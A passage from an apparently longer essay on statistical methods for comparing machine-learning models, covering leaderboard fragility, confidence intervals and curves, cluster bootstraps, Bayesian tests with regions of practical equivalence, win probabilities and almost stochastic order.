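| LiveBench | Language models, updated questions | 21 | 44% | 49% |
| Open ASR | Speech recognition | 8 | 46% | 9% |
| VBench | Video generation | 16 | 54% | 36% |
| TabArena, regression | Tabular data | 13 | 58% | 38% |
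| TabArena, multiclass | Tabular data | 8 | 59% | 7% |
| TabArena, binary | Tabular data | 30 | 61% | 44% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | Forecasting | 72 | 62% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | Forecasting | 72 | 75% | 65% |

The two forecasting rows use the same models and data. Squaring the errors gives large errors more weight, so a few unusual datasets can decide the ranking. Fragility was also more common near the top of a leaderboard, where researchers make most claims about the state of the art. On HELM MMLU, 53% of pairs among the top 10 models were fragile, compared with 20% among the top 60.

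One objection is that practitioners only need to know which model is best on average. Oh accepts that a mean score helps an engineer choose a model but denies that it shows the model is better in general. Someone looking for a chemistry tutor could pick the model with the best average over 57 subjects and find that it is weak in chemistry. This is a good reason to publish results for each subject, although a user who needs all the subjects equally may reasonably prefer the model with the higher mean.

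Another objection is that the thresholds are too strict. Oh replies that they are lenient, noting that Bouthillier and colleagues had recommended a 75% probability of winning. When Oh lowered the required win rate to a bare majority, between 35% and 75% of pairs were still fragile, depending on the leaderboard. (Elsewhere Oh writes that the rate stays above 50% on all ten even under the most lenient single threshold, which these figures contradict.)

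Oh argues that even if researchers already know rankings are noisy, this knowledge has had little effect, because bold claims help authors publish and conferences do not penalise exaggeration. This puts authors who describe results cautiously at a disadvantage, so Oh wants conferences to set common rules, as medical journals did with the CONSORT checklist for reporting clinical trials. Authors could write "ranks first on this benchmark" and give the win rate and effect size beside it.

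### Thresholds without known error rates

Oh presents the checks as diagnostics rather than requirements for publication. But a rule that separates adequate leads from fragile ones works much like a significance test, and two of the three checks are familiar tests with unusual thresholds.

The paired t statistic equals d√k, so requiring an effect size d above 0.2 is the same as requiring t to exceed 0.2√k. The table shows how often two equally good models would differ by at least this much, assuming independent datasets and normally distributed differences.

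| Datasets | t required by the effect-size check | Chance of passing for equally good models | t required for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.57 | 59% | 2.36 |
| 57 | 1.51 | 14% | 2.00 |

The win-rate check is a lenient version of the sign test. With eight datasets, five wins are enough. If two models are equally good and never tie, one or the other will win at least five about 73% of the time. The checks are poor at preventing false alarms on the small benchmarks where chance matters most.

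This also weakens Oh's answer to the objection that more tasks would make rankings stable. Oh argues that tasks in a benchmark often share data sources and design choices, so adding more provides less new evidence than it seems to. To support this, Oh took random samples of the MMLU subjects and found that 30% of pairs were fragile with 7 subjects and 39% with all 57. But the checks are easier to pass by luck with 7 subjects. The breakdown check also becomes stricter as subjects are added, because with 7 subjects a model fails only if removing one ends its lead, while with 57 it fails if removing 11 does. The experiment therefore cannot show that the tasks are too similar, although they may well be.

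Unlike a p-value, the breakdown point can show that a lead would disappear without a few favourable datasets. Such a lead can still be statistically significant, and readers may want to know which datasets it depends on. On the forecasting benchmark with squared errors, 65% of pairs were significant but only 25% passed all three checks, so at least 40% were both significant and fragile. The number of significant pairs is probably too high, however, because Oh counted four forecasting horizons on each of 18 datasets as 72 separate tasks.

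On the speech-recognition leaderboard, which has eight datasets, 54% of pairs passed all of Oh's checks but only 9% differed significantly, so at least 45% passed without a significant difference. Some of those differences may be real, since a Wilcoxon test on eight datasets has little power, but passing the checks is not enough to establish that they are.

### When a description is enough

A researcher who has data on every case of interest doesn't need a significance test to describe them. Suppose a hospital ran two diagnostic programs on all 3,000 recordings it made last year, and one made 412 mistakes while the other made 431. The first program made fewer mistakes on those recordings, whatever the p-value. Uncertainty arises when the hospital uses the counts to choose a program for next year's patients.

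The win rate over MMLU's 57 subjects is a fact and needs no error rate if a reader cares only about those exact questions and the two models' recorded answers. But for a reader who wants to know which model is better at chemistry, the chemistry questions are only a sample of those that someone could ask.

Exploratory work can also rely on descriptive statistics. A researcher deciding which of eight architectures to try on a new dataset can start with the one that has the best median and IQR, because the next experiment will check the choice. Publishing all 800 scores, labelled by architecture and split, would make the exploration more useful to others, who could then calculate the paired differences, the win rates and the variation within each test group.

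A researcher can limit a claim to the splits that were run. "TransformEEG had the highest median in these 100 runs with seed 42" is true and needs no test, unlike the claim of "superior generalizability". But others may repeat the number without its limits. *MambaPD* (2026), a paper on another network for detecting Parkinson's disease, gives TransformEEG's result as 80.1% and adds that "the median was 78.45%". Both figures are medians, one with the refinements to training and one without. The passage compares them with a 79% accuracy for another classifier on different data and omits the seed and the IQR.

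## Intervals and probabilities in place of significance tests

A reader who sees TransformEEG's 78.45% quoted in another paper cannot tell how much the figure would change if the study were repeated. Drummond objects to significance tests, as do Benavoli and colleagues, but they all want researchers to report this kind of uncertainty. Researchers can report it as an interval around one model's lead over another, or as the probability that the lead is large enough to matter.

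### Confidence intervals for the lead

The simplest replacement for a p-value is a confidence interval for the paired difference. The researcher takes the mean difference and adds and subtracts a multiple of its standard error, about two for a 95% interval and somewhat more for small samples. If many researchers repeated the study and each calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

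For the ten per-fold differences with a corrected p-value of 0.09, an author could write that A led by 1.5 points and that the data are compatible with anything from a deficit of 0.3 points to a lead of 3.3. This interval depends on the same assumed correlation between folds as the corrected t-test.

The interval has to be for the difference between the models' scores. Many papers give each model its own error bar, and readers check whether the bars overlap. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) warns that overlapping 95% intervals are not evidence of a non-significant difference. The earlier models scored 80% and 78% on the same 1,000 items. Their separate intervals, 77.5% to 82.5% and 75.4% to 80.6%, overlap by about three points. But if the models disagreed on only 30 items, the interval for the difference is 0.9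 to 3.1 points, which excludes zero. Williams makes the same complaint about the NeurIPS checklist, whose item on statistics mainly covers error bars for each algorithm and so ignores pairing.

The 95% level is only a convention. A confidence curve avoids choosing one by plotting the intervals at every level together. The statistician Allan Birnbaum described such curves in 1961, and Berrar recommends them for comparing classifiers. These are some of the intervals that make up the curve for the ten folds:

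| Confidence level | Interval for A's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| 80% | 0.4 to 2.6 |
| 90% | 0.1 to 2.9 |
| 95% | −0.3 to 3.3 |
| 99% | −1.1 to 4.1 |

The plotted curve peaks at 1.5 points and falls on both sides. Its height at any value is the p-value for the hypothesis that the true lead equals that value. The height is 0.09 at both zero and 3 points, so anyone who says the data fail to rule out a lead of zero should add that they equally fail to rule out a lead of 3 points.

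Berrar shows why confidence curves help when studies seem to conflict. He compared a random forest with a single decision tree on one dataset, using five ways of splitting the data. Three of the five gave a significant difference and two did not, which would look like a contradiction if five groups had published them separately. The five curves largely agreed, and the random forest led by about 6 points on average. The drawback is the space the curves take up, since comparing eight models with each other would need 28 curves, or seven if the researcher compares the others with one reference model.

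### Resampling people instead of windows

The formula for an interval works for a mean, but medians and balanced accuracy over people with different numbers of windows have no equally simple formula. The bootstrap uses simulation instead. The researcher draws a new sample from the test data at random, with replacement, so that some cases appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the statistic. After repeating both steps thousands of times, the researcher takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

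The choice of what to resample matters a great deal. *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical decisions based on patients' health records, draws patients and keeps all the decisions for each one. Accuracy in each resample is the number of correct decisions divided by the total number of decisions for the drawn patients. In an EEG comparison, the researcher would likewise draw people and keep all their windows. To get an interval for one architecture's lead over another, the researcher scores both on the same drawn people in each resample and subtracts one score from the other.

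Resampling individual windows would make the interval too narrow. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, explains that a bootstrap over correlated rows understates the variance just as a test on those rows does. For one set of results, the researchers had kept only the overall rate from 670 generated answers to 52 prompts, so they could not resample prompts. They calculated the interval as if they had 52 observations. At a rate of 50%, that gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, compared with about 4 for 670 observations.

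The size of the error depends on how similar the cases within a cluster are. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard formula for the factor by which clustering inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of cases per cluster, and the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how similar cases in the same cluster are. The 81 people in the data-partitioning study had about 106 windows each. With an ICC of 0.3, chosen for illustration, the design effect would be about 33. The 8,608 windows would carry about as much information as 264 independent windows, and an interval that treated the windows as independent would be nearly six times too narrow.

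Real clusters are often milder than that. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares research ideas from four language models in 1,200 pairs, drawn from 200 sets of background literature. Resampling whole sets instead of individual pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the order of the models was the same in all 10,000 resamples. In contrast, *Resolution Diagnostics* examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects. After correcting for clustering by subject, it found that separating five or six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models would require more questions than the benchmark contains. A researcher can't know in advance which situation applies, and resampling the right unit requires no extra model training.

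Like the sign test over people, a bootstrap over people treats the trained networks as fixed, so it supports a claim about how these networks would compare on new people from the same source. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hierarchical bootstrap, which can account for more variation by drawing people and then texts within each person. This gives wider intervals than keeping each person's texts intact. The paper also notes that bootstrap intervals are erratic in small samples when the rate is close to 0 or 1, and proposes adding an invented person to the data to stabilize them.

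Drawing seeds and people independently makes the interval cover retraining as well. But every seed's networks are tested on the same people, and some networks happen to suit some people. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) points out that independent draws count this interaction about three times, which makes the interval too wide. An interval that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow, but an author should say which method produced it.

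### The probability that a lead is large enough to matter

A confidence interval does not give the probability that model A is better than model B. To calculate that probability, a researcher needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible difference in performance was before the experiment. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to produce a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each difference is afterwards.

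For cross-validation, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues recommend a version called the Bayesian correlated t-test. If the prior favours no particular lead, the posterior for the true mean difference is a Student t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom, where J is the number of scores. It is centred on the observed mean difference, and its scale is the standard error from Nadeau and Bengio's correction. The Bayesian 95% interval for the ten folds is therefore also −0.3 to 3.3 points, but an author can write that, given the model and the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true lead is in this interval.

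The more useful addition is a region of practical equivalence, which is a range of differences that the researcher considers too small to matter. The researcher sets this range before seeing the results. Benavoli and colleagues suggest ±1 percentage point for classification accuracy. The region divides the posterior into three parts. For the ten folds, the posterior has a centre of 1.5 and a scale of 0.79, so the region's upper limit, a lead of 1 point, is 0.63 scale units below the centre, and its lower limit, a deficit of 1 point, is 3.17 scale units below it.

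| Conclusion | Range of true lead | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A is practically better | Above 1 point | 0.73 |
| A and B are practically equivalent | −1 to 1 point | 0.27 |
| B is practically better | Below −1 point | 0.01 |

The probabilities add up to 1 before rounding. Benavoli and colleagues suggest announcing a conclusion only if its probability exceeds 0.95, so these folds don't support a conclusion. An author could still write that A has a 73% probability of being more than a point better and is very unlikely to be more than a point worse. Someone who has to choose between the two models now can use that sentence more easily than a p-value of 0.09.

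Benavoli and colleagues tried the method on 54 datasets, comparing naive Bayes with a refinement called AODE. They ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times on each dataset and compared the Bayesian decisions with those of the corrected t-test.

| Corrected t-test | Practically different | Practically equivalent | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (19 datasets) | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| Not significant (35 datasets) | 0 | 6 | 29 |

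The hepatitis dataset is the clearest example of what the region adds. The t-test found a significant difference (p = 0.048), but practically all of the posterior lay within one point of zero. The region also separates the six equivalent datasets in the lower row from the 29 where the data were too weak to decide, which a non-significant result alone could not do.

Dependent folds remain a problem for this method. Benavoli and colleagues explain that the correlation between folds cannot be estimated from the data, because under their model its most likely value is zero whatever the scores. They therefore use the same substitute as Nadeau and Bengio. If the folds were independent, the probability that A is practically better would be 0.81 instead of 0.73. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be 0.68.

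### Four classifiers and a mouse that may be hidden

Williams applies a Bayesian t-test to the earlier example of spotting a mouse on video, comparing logistic regression with each of three other classifiers: naive Bayes, a support vector machine and a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron). Logistic regression is the baseline because Williams and two co-authors had chosen it from the validation results in an earlier study. The score is the logarithm of the probability that a classifier gave to the correct answer.

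Averaging the 20,343 test seconds into 176 observations, one per mouse and clip, removes the need to model dependence between seconds of the same clip. A log probability has no obvious threshold for practical importance, so the region of practical equivalence is ±0.1 standard deviations of the paired differences, a common default.

| Logistic regression compared with | Practically better | Equivalent | Practically worse | Ordinary p-value |
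|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.326 | 0.660 | 0.014 | 0.38 |

Williams then shows that the seemingly conclusive first row is misleading. The raw outputs of a support vector machine are not well-calibrated probabilities, so a score based on log probabilities penalises it for a flaw that is easy to fix. After Platt scaling, a standard adjustment that turns such outputs into better probabilities, none of the three comparisons with logistic regression gave a decision. The posterior probability of 1.0 gave no more protection against an unsuitable score than a tiny p-value would have.

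Another reason for the lack of a decision is that the sample was too small. With 176 observations, the standard error is 0.075 standard deviations, while the region of equivalence extends only 0.1 on either side of zero. Even if two classifiers had exactly the same average score, the probability of equivalence would be only 0.81, so the 0.95 rule could not have found any two classifiers equivalent in this study. It would have needed nearly 400 observations. Researchers who plan to claim equivalence should make this calculation before the experiment, just as they would calculate the power of a test.

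Treating the seconds as independent would have hidden the problem. The perceptron's average score differed from that of logistic regression by 0.066 standard deviations, and the same standardised difference on 20,343 independent observations would make the probability of equivalence practically 1.

Williams's other example compares the graph network with the language model on eleven language pairs, using a Bayesian version of McNemar's test. The test estimates each model's share of the cases that only one of them got right, and treats the models as equivalent if the shares are between about 45% and 55%. On Danish–English, the ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.045 in favour of the graph network. The Bayesian version gave a probability of 0.57 that the graph network was practically better and 0.43 that the two were equivalent. It reached a decision only on Turkish–English, with a probability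 of 0.996 that the language model was practically better.

A hierarchical model, which treats the eleven language pairs as draws from a larger population, then predicts the result for a new pair. The probability is 0.74 that the language model and the graph network would be practically equivalent on it, 0.21 that the language model would be better and 0.05 that the graph network would be. Researchers can therefore make claims about untested pairs, provided that those pairs resemble the eleven.

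Williams ends with a checklist. Researchers should decide whether their question concerns predictors, learning algorithms or several tasks, choose a loss that fits the application, and identify the fixed and random factors before designing the experiment. They should then check their chosen test's assumptions, including independence, and report what they infer from the test. The last item is "THINK!", a warning against applying any test blindly.

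### How often one algorithm beats another

The average lead matters less to someone who will train an algorithm only once. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends estimating P(A > B), the probability that A scores higher than B in a single run when the data split, the initial weights and as many other random choices as possible all vary. The estimate is simply the share of paired runs that A wins. A percentile bootstrap over the pairs gives a 95% interval, and the conclusion depends on where the interval lies:

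| Interval for P(A > B) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Lower end at or below 0.5 | None, because noise could explain the result |
| Lower end above 0.5, upper end at or below 0.75 | A wins more often, but by too little to matter |
| Lower end above 0.5, upper end above 0.75 | A is better |

Bouthillier and colleagues chose 0.75 because it separated ordinary fluctuations from published improvements on their five tasks, and say each research community should set its own standard. If the two algorithms' scores are normal, unpaired and equally variable, an algorithm that wins 75% of the time leads by about one standard deviation of a single run's score. In simulations with 50 splits, the rule gave false alarms about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of the improvements that mattered, while comparing single runs missed about 75% of them.

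Under the rule, A can count as better even if it wins fewer than 75% of paired runs. For example, if A wins 20 of 29 runs (69%), the bootstrap interval is 0.52 to 0.86. A then counts as better, although the data are also compatible with A winning barely more than half the time. Authors should therefore publish the interval and should not write that A wins at least three runs in four.

This example uses 29 runs, the number Bouthillier and colleagues recommend for a 5% risk of missing an algorithm that truly wins 75% of the time. Their formula comes from the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B. Counting only the wins within 29 pairs uses less information. A would need at least 20 wins, and an algorithm with a true rate of 75% would fall short 17% of the time. Reducing that risk to about 5% would take more than 40 pairs.

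The bootstrap also assumes the pairs are independent, but they are not when all the splits come from one dataset. With nested scores like TransformEEG's, it would be better to resample the ten test groups and keep all ten pairs from each, though ten groups are few for a bootstrap. Bouthillier and colleagues add that their framework does not apply to finished models that a researcher can only query, because the test data are then the only source of variation.

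P(A > B) measures A's lead relative to the variation between runs, which may not match what a user cares about. If A always scores 0.1 points higher than B, it wins every run. If A usually scores 0.1 points higher but occasionally fails to learn, it might still win 95% of runs, but a clinic could reasonably prefer B.

### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Almost stochastic order takes such failures into account because it compares two algorithms at every percentile. Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019), in *Deep Dominance*, proposed it for neural networks because the result of training depends on random choices. The test estimates a violation ratio:

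ε = (sum of squared gaps at percentiles where A is below B) / (sum of squared gaps at all percentiles)

A ratio of 0 means A is at least as good at every percentile, and a ratio of 1 means the same for B. In the calculation for the nine accuracies from the first example, sorting each row separately pairs the worst score with the worst, the second-worst with the second-worst, and so on.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
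|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (%) | 72 | 79 | 81 | 83 | 84 | 85 | 86 | 88 | 90 |
| B (%) | 75 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 84 | 84 | 85 | 85 | 88 |
| A − B | −3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The squared gaps add up to 27. The two lowest ranks, where A is behind, contribute 10 of this, so the ratio is 10/27, or 0.37. A's worst run accounts for 9 of the 10.

The test adds a margin for uncertainty, which it calculates with a bootstrap. The threshold can in principle be anything up to 0.5, but Ulmer and colleagues found that 0.2 balanced the two kinds of error better. Algorithm A would fail at 0.2 even without the margin. When an algorithm passes, Ulmer and colleagues suggest in their documentation reporting that its score distribution is stochastically dominant over the other's, along with the confidence level, the number of seeds and the value of ε with its margin.

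TransformEEG shows a limitation of this method. If two algorithms have normally distributed scores with the same median but different spreads, each is ahead at half of the percentiles and the ratio is exactly 0.5. An algorithm therefore gains no advantage under almost stochastic order from consistency alone. If the baseline scores were roughly normal, the published medians and IQRs would give TransformEEG a ratio of about 0.23 against ShallowNet, which is slightly too high even before any margin is added. ShallowNet benefits at the top percentiles because its scores are more spread out and its best networks score higher than TransformEEG's best.

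The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution beyond some mild mathematical conditions, which answers one of Del Pup and colleagues' objections to tests. It does not answer their main objection, because the bootstrap draws scores as if they were independent. With 100 nested scores, the margin would therefore be too small. Sorting the scores separately also discards the pairing.

### What the alternatives escape and what they share with tests

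Critics sometimes dismiss confidence intervals as significance tests in disguise, and they have a point, since a corrected 95% interval excludes zero exactly when the corrected t-test gives a p-value below 0.05. Bouthillier and colleagues' rule requires the interval for P(A > B) to exclude 0.5, so with 29 pairs it amounts to a sign test that requires 20 wins. Almost stochastic order also has an explicit null hypothesis, that ε is at least as large as the threshold.

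The Bayesian rule can be more lenient than the significance test. In the ten-fold example, with no region of practical equivalence, the posterior probability that A is better is 0.955, which passes the 0.95 threshold, although the two-sided p-value is 0.09. The results differ because a 0.95 threshold for A alone corresponds to a one-sided test at the 0.05 level.

An interval still gives readers more information than the test derived from it. It shows both the size of the lead and the precision of the measurement, which a p-value combines into one number. Readers can also use an interval to support a claim that two models are equivalent. *Equivalence testing and run-count design* notes that an equivalence test at the 5% level uses the 90% interval, and the models count as equivalent if the whole interval lies within the chosen margin.

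The choice of margin is a more serious weakness. The same ten differences can support opposite conclusions:

| Region of practical equivalence | A practically better | Equivalent | Decision at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.955 | 0 | A is better |
| ±1 point | 0.73 | 0.27 | None |
| ±2 points | 0.27 | 0.73 | None |
| ±3 points | 0.045 | 0.955 | Equivalent |

A researcher who proposes A could choose no region, and one who wants to show that a cheaper B is just as good could choose one of three points. Williams points out that the right margin depends on the level of performance. A one-point gain removes one error in five at 95% accuracy, but one in 25 at 75%. The default of 0.1 standard deviations avoids an arbitrary choice by the researcher, but it makes practical importance depend on how noisy the scores are.

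The result also depends on the prior. The calculations above treat a 20-point lead as just as plausible beforehand as a half-point lead, which hardly anyone believes about two competent models. If true leads instead vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, the probability that A is practically better falls from 0.73 to about 0.45. This is a good reason to show the whole posterior or confidence curve, so that readers who prefer another margin can apply it themselves. If a comparison is meant to give a verdict, researchers should record the margin and the prior before they have the results.

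The alternatives avoid some objections to p-values better than others. Only the Bayesian methods give the probability of a hypothesis. Intervals, curves and posteriors all show the size of a lead separately from the precision of the estimate. The violation ratio has no units and does not show how many more patients a network would diagnose correctly. A region of practical equivalence answers the objection that two models are never exactly equal, because more data then makes it easier to recognise a trivial difference as trivial.

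Benavoli and colleagues also say that a posterior, unlike a p-value or a confidence interval, does not depend on the researcher's sampling intentions. This is true of the formula, but those intentions can still affect how often the conclusion is wrong. With the flat prior and no region of practical equivalence, a researcher who keeps adding data until the probability passes 0.95 will declare one of two equal models better far more than 5% of the time. Readers therefore still need to know how the researchers searched, as Mayo demands.

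The problem of multiple comparisons also remains. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification* widens its intervals with a Bonferroni correction, which for 28 pairs means 99.8% intervals, and Ulmer and colleagues' software applies the same correction by default. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest raising the 0.75 threshold when there are many algorithms, although they accept that choosing a winner among hundreds of contestants is partly arbitrary.

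The problem that led Del Pup and colleagues to omit a test also affects all of these methods. An interval, a posterior or a win rate from 100 overlapping splits requires an assumption about how strongly the scores are correlated. But a wrong assumption does less harm when readers can see its effect. Reporting the interval for TransformEEG's lead under two or three plausible correlations would tell readers more than a p-value or a bare ranking, and would not require retraining the networks.
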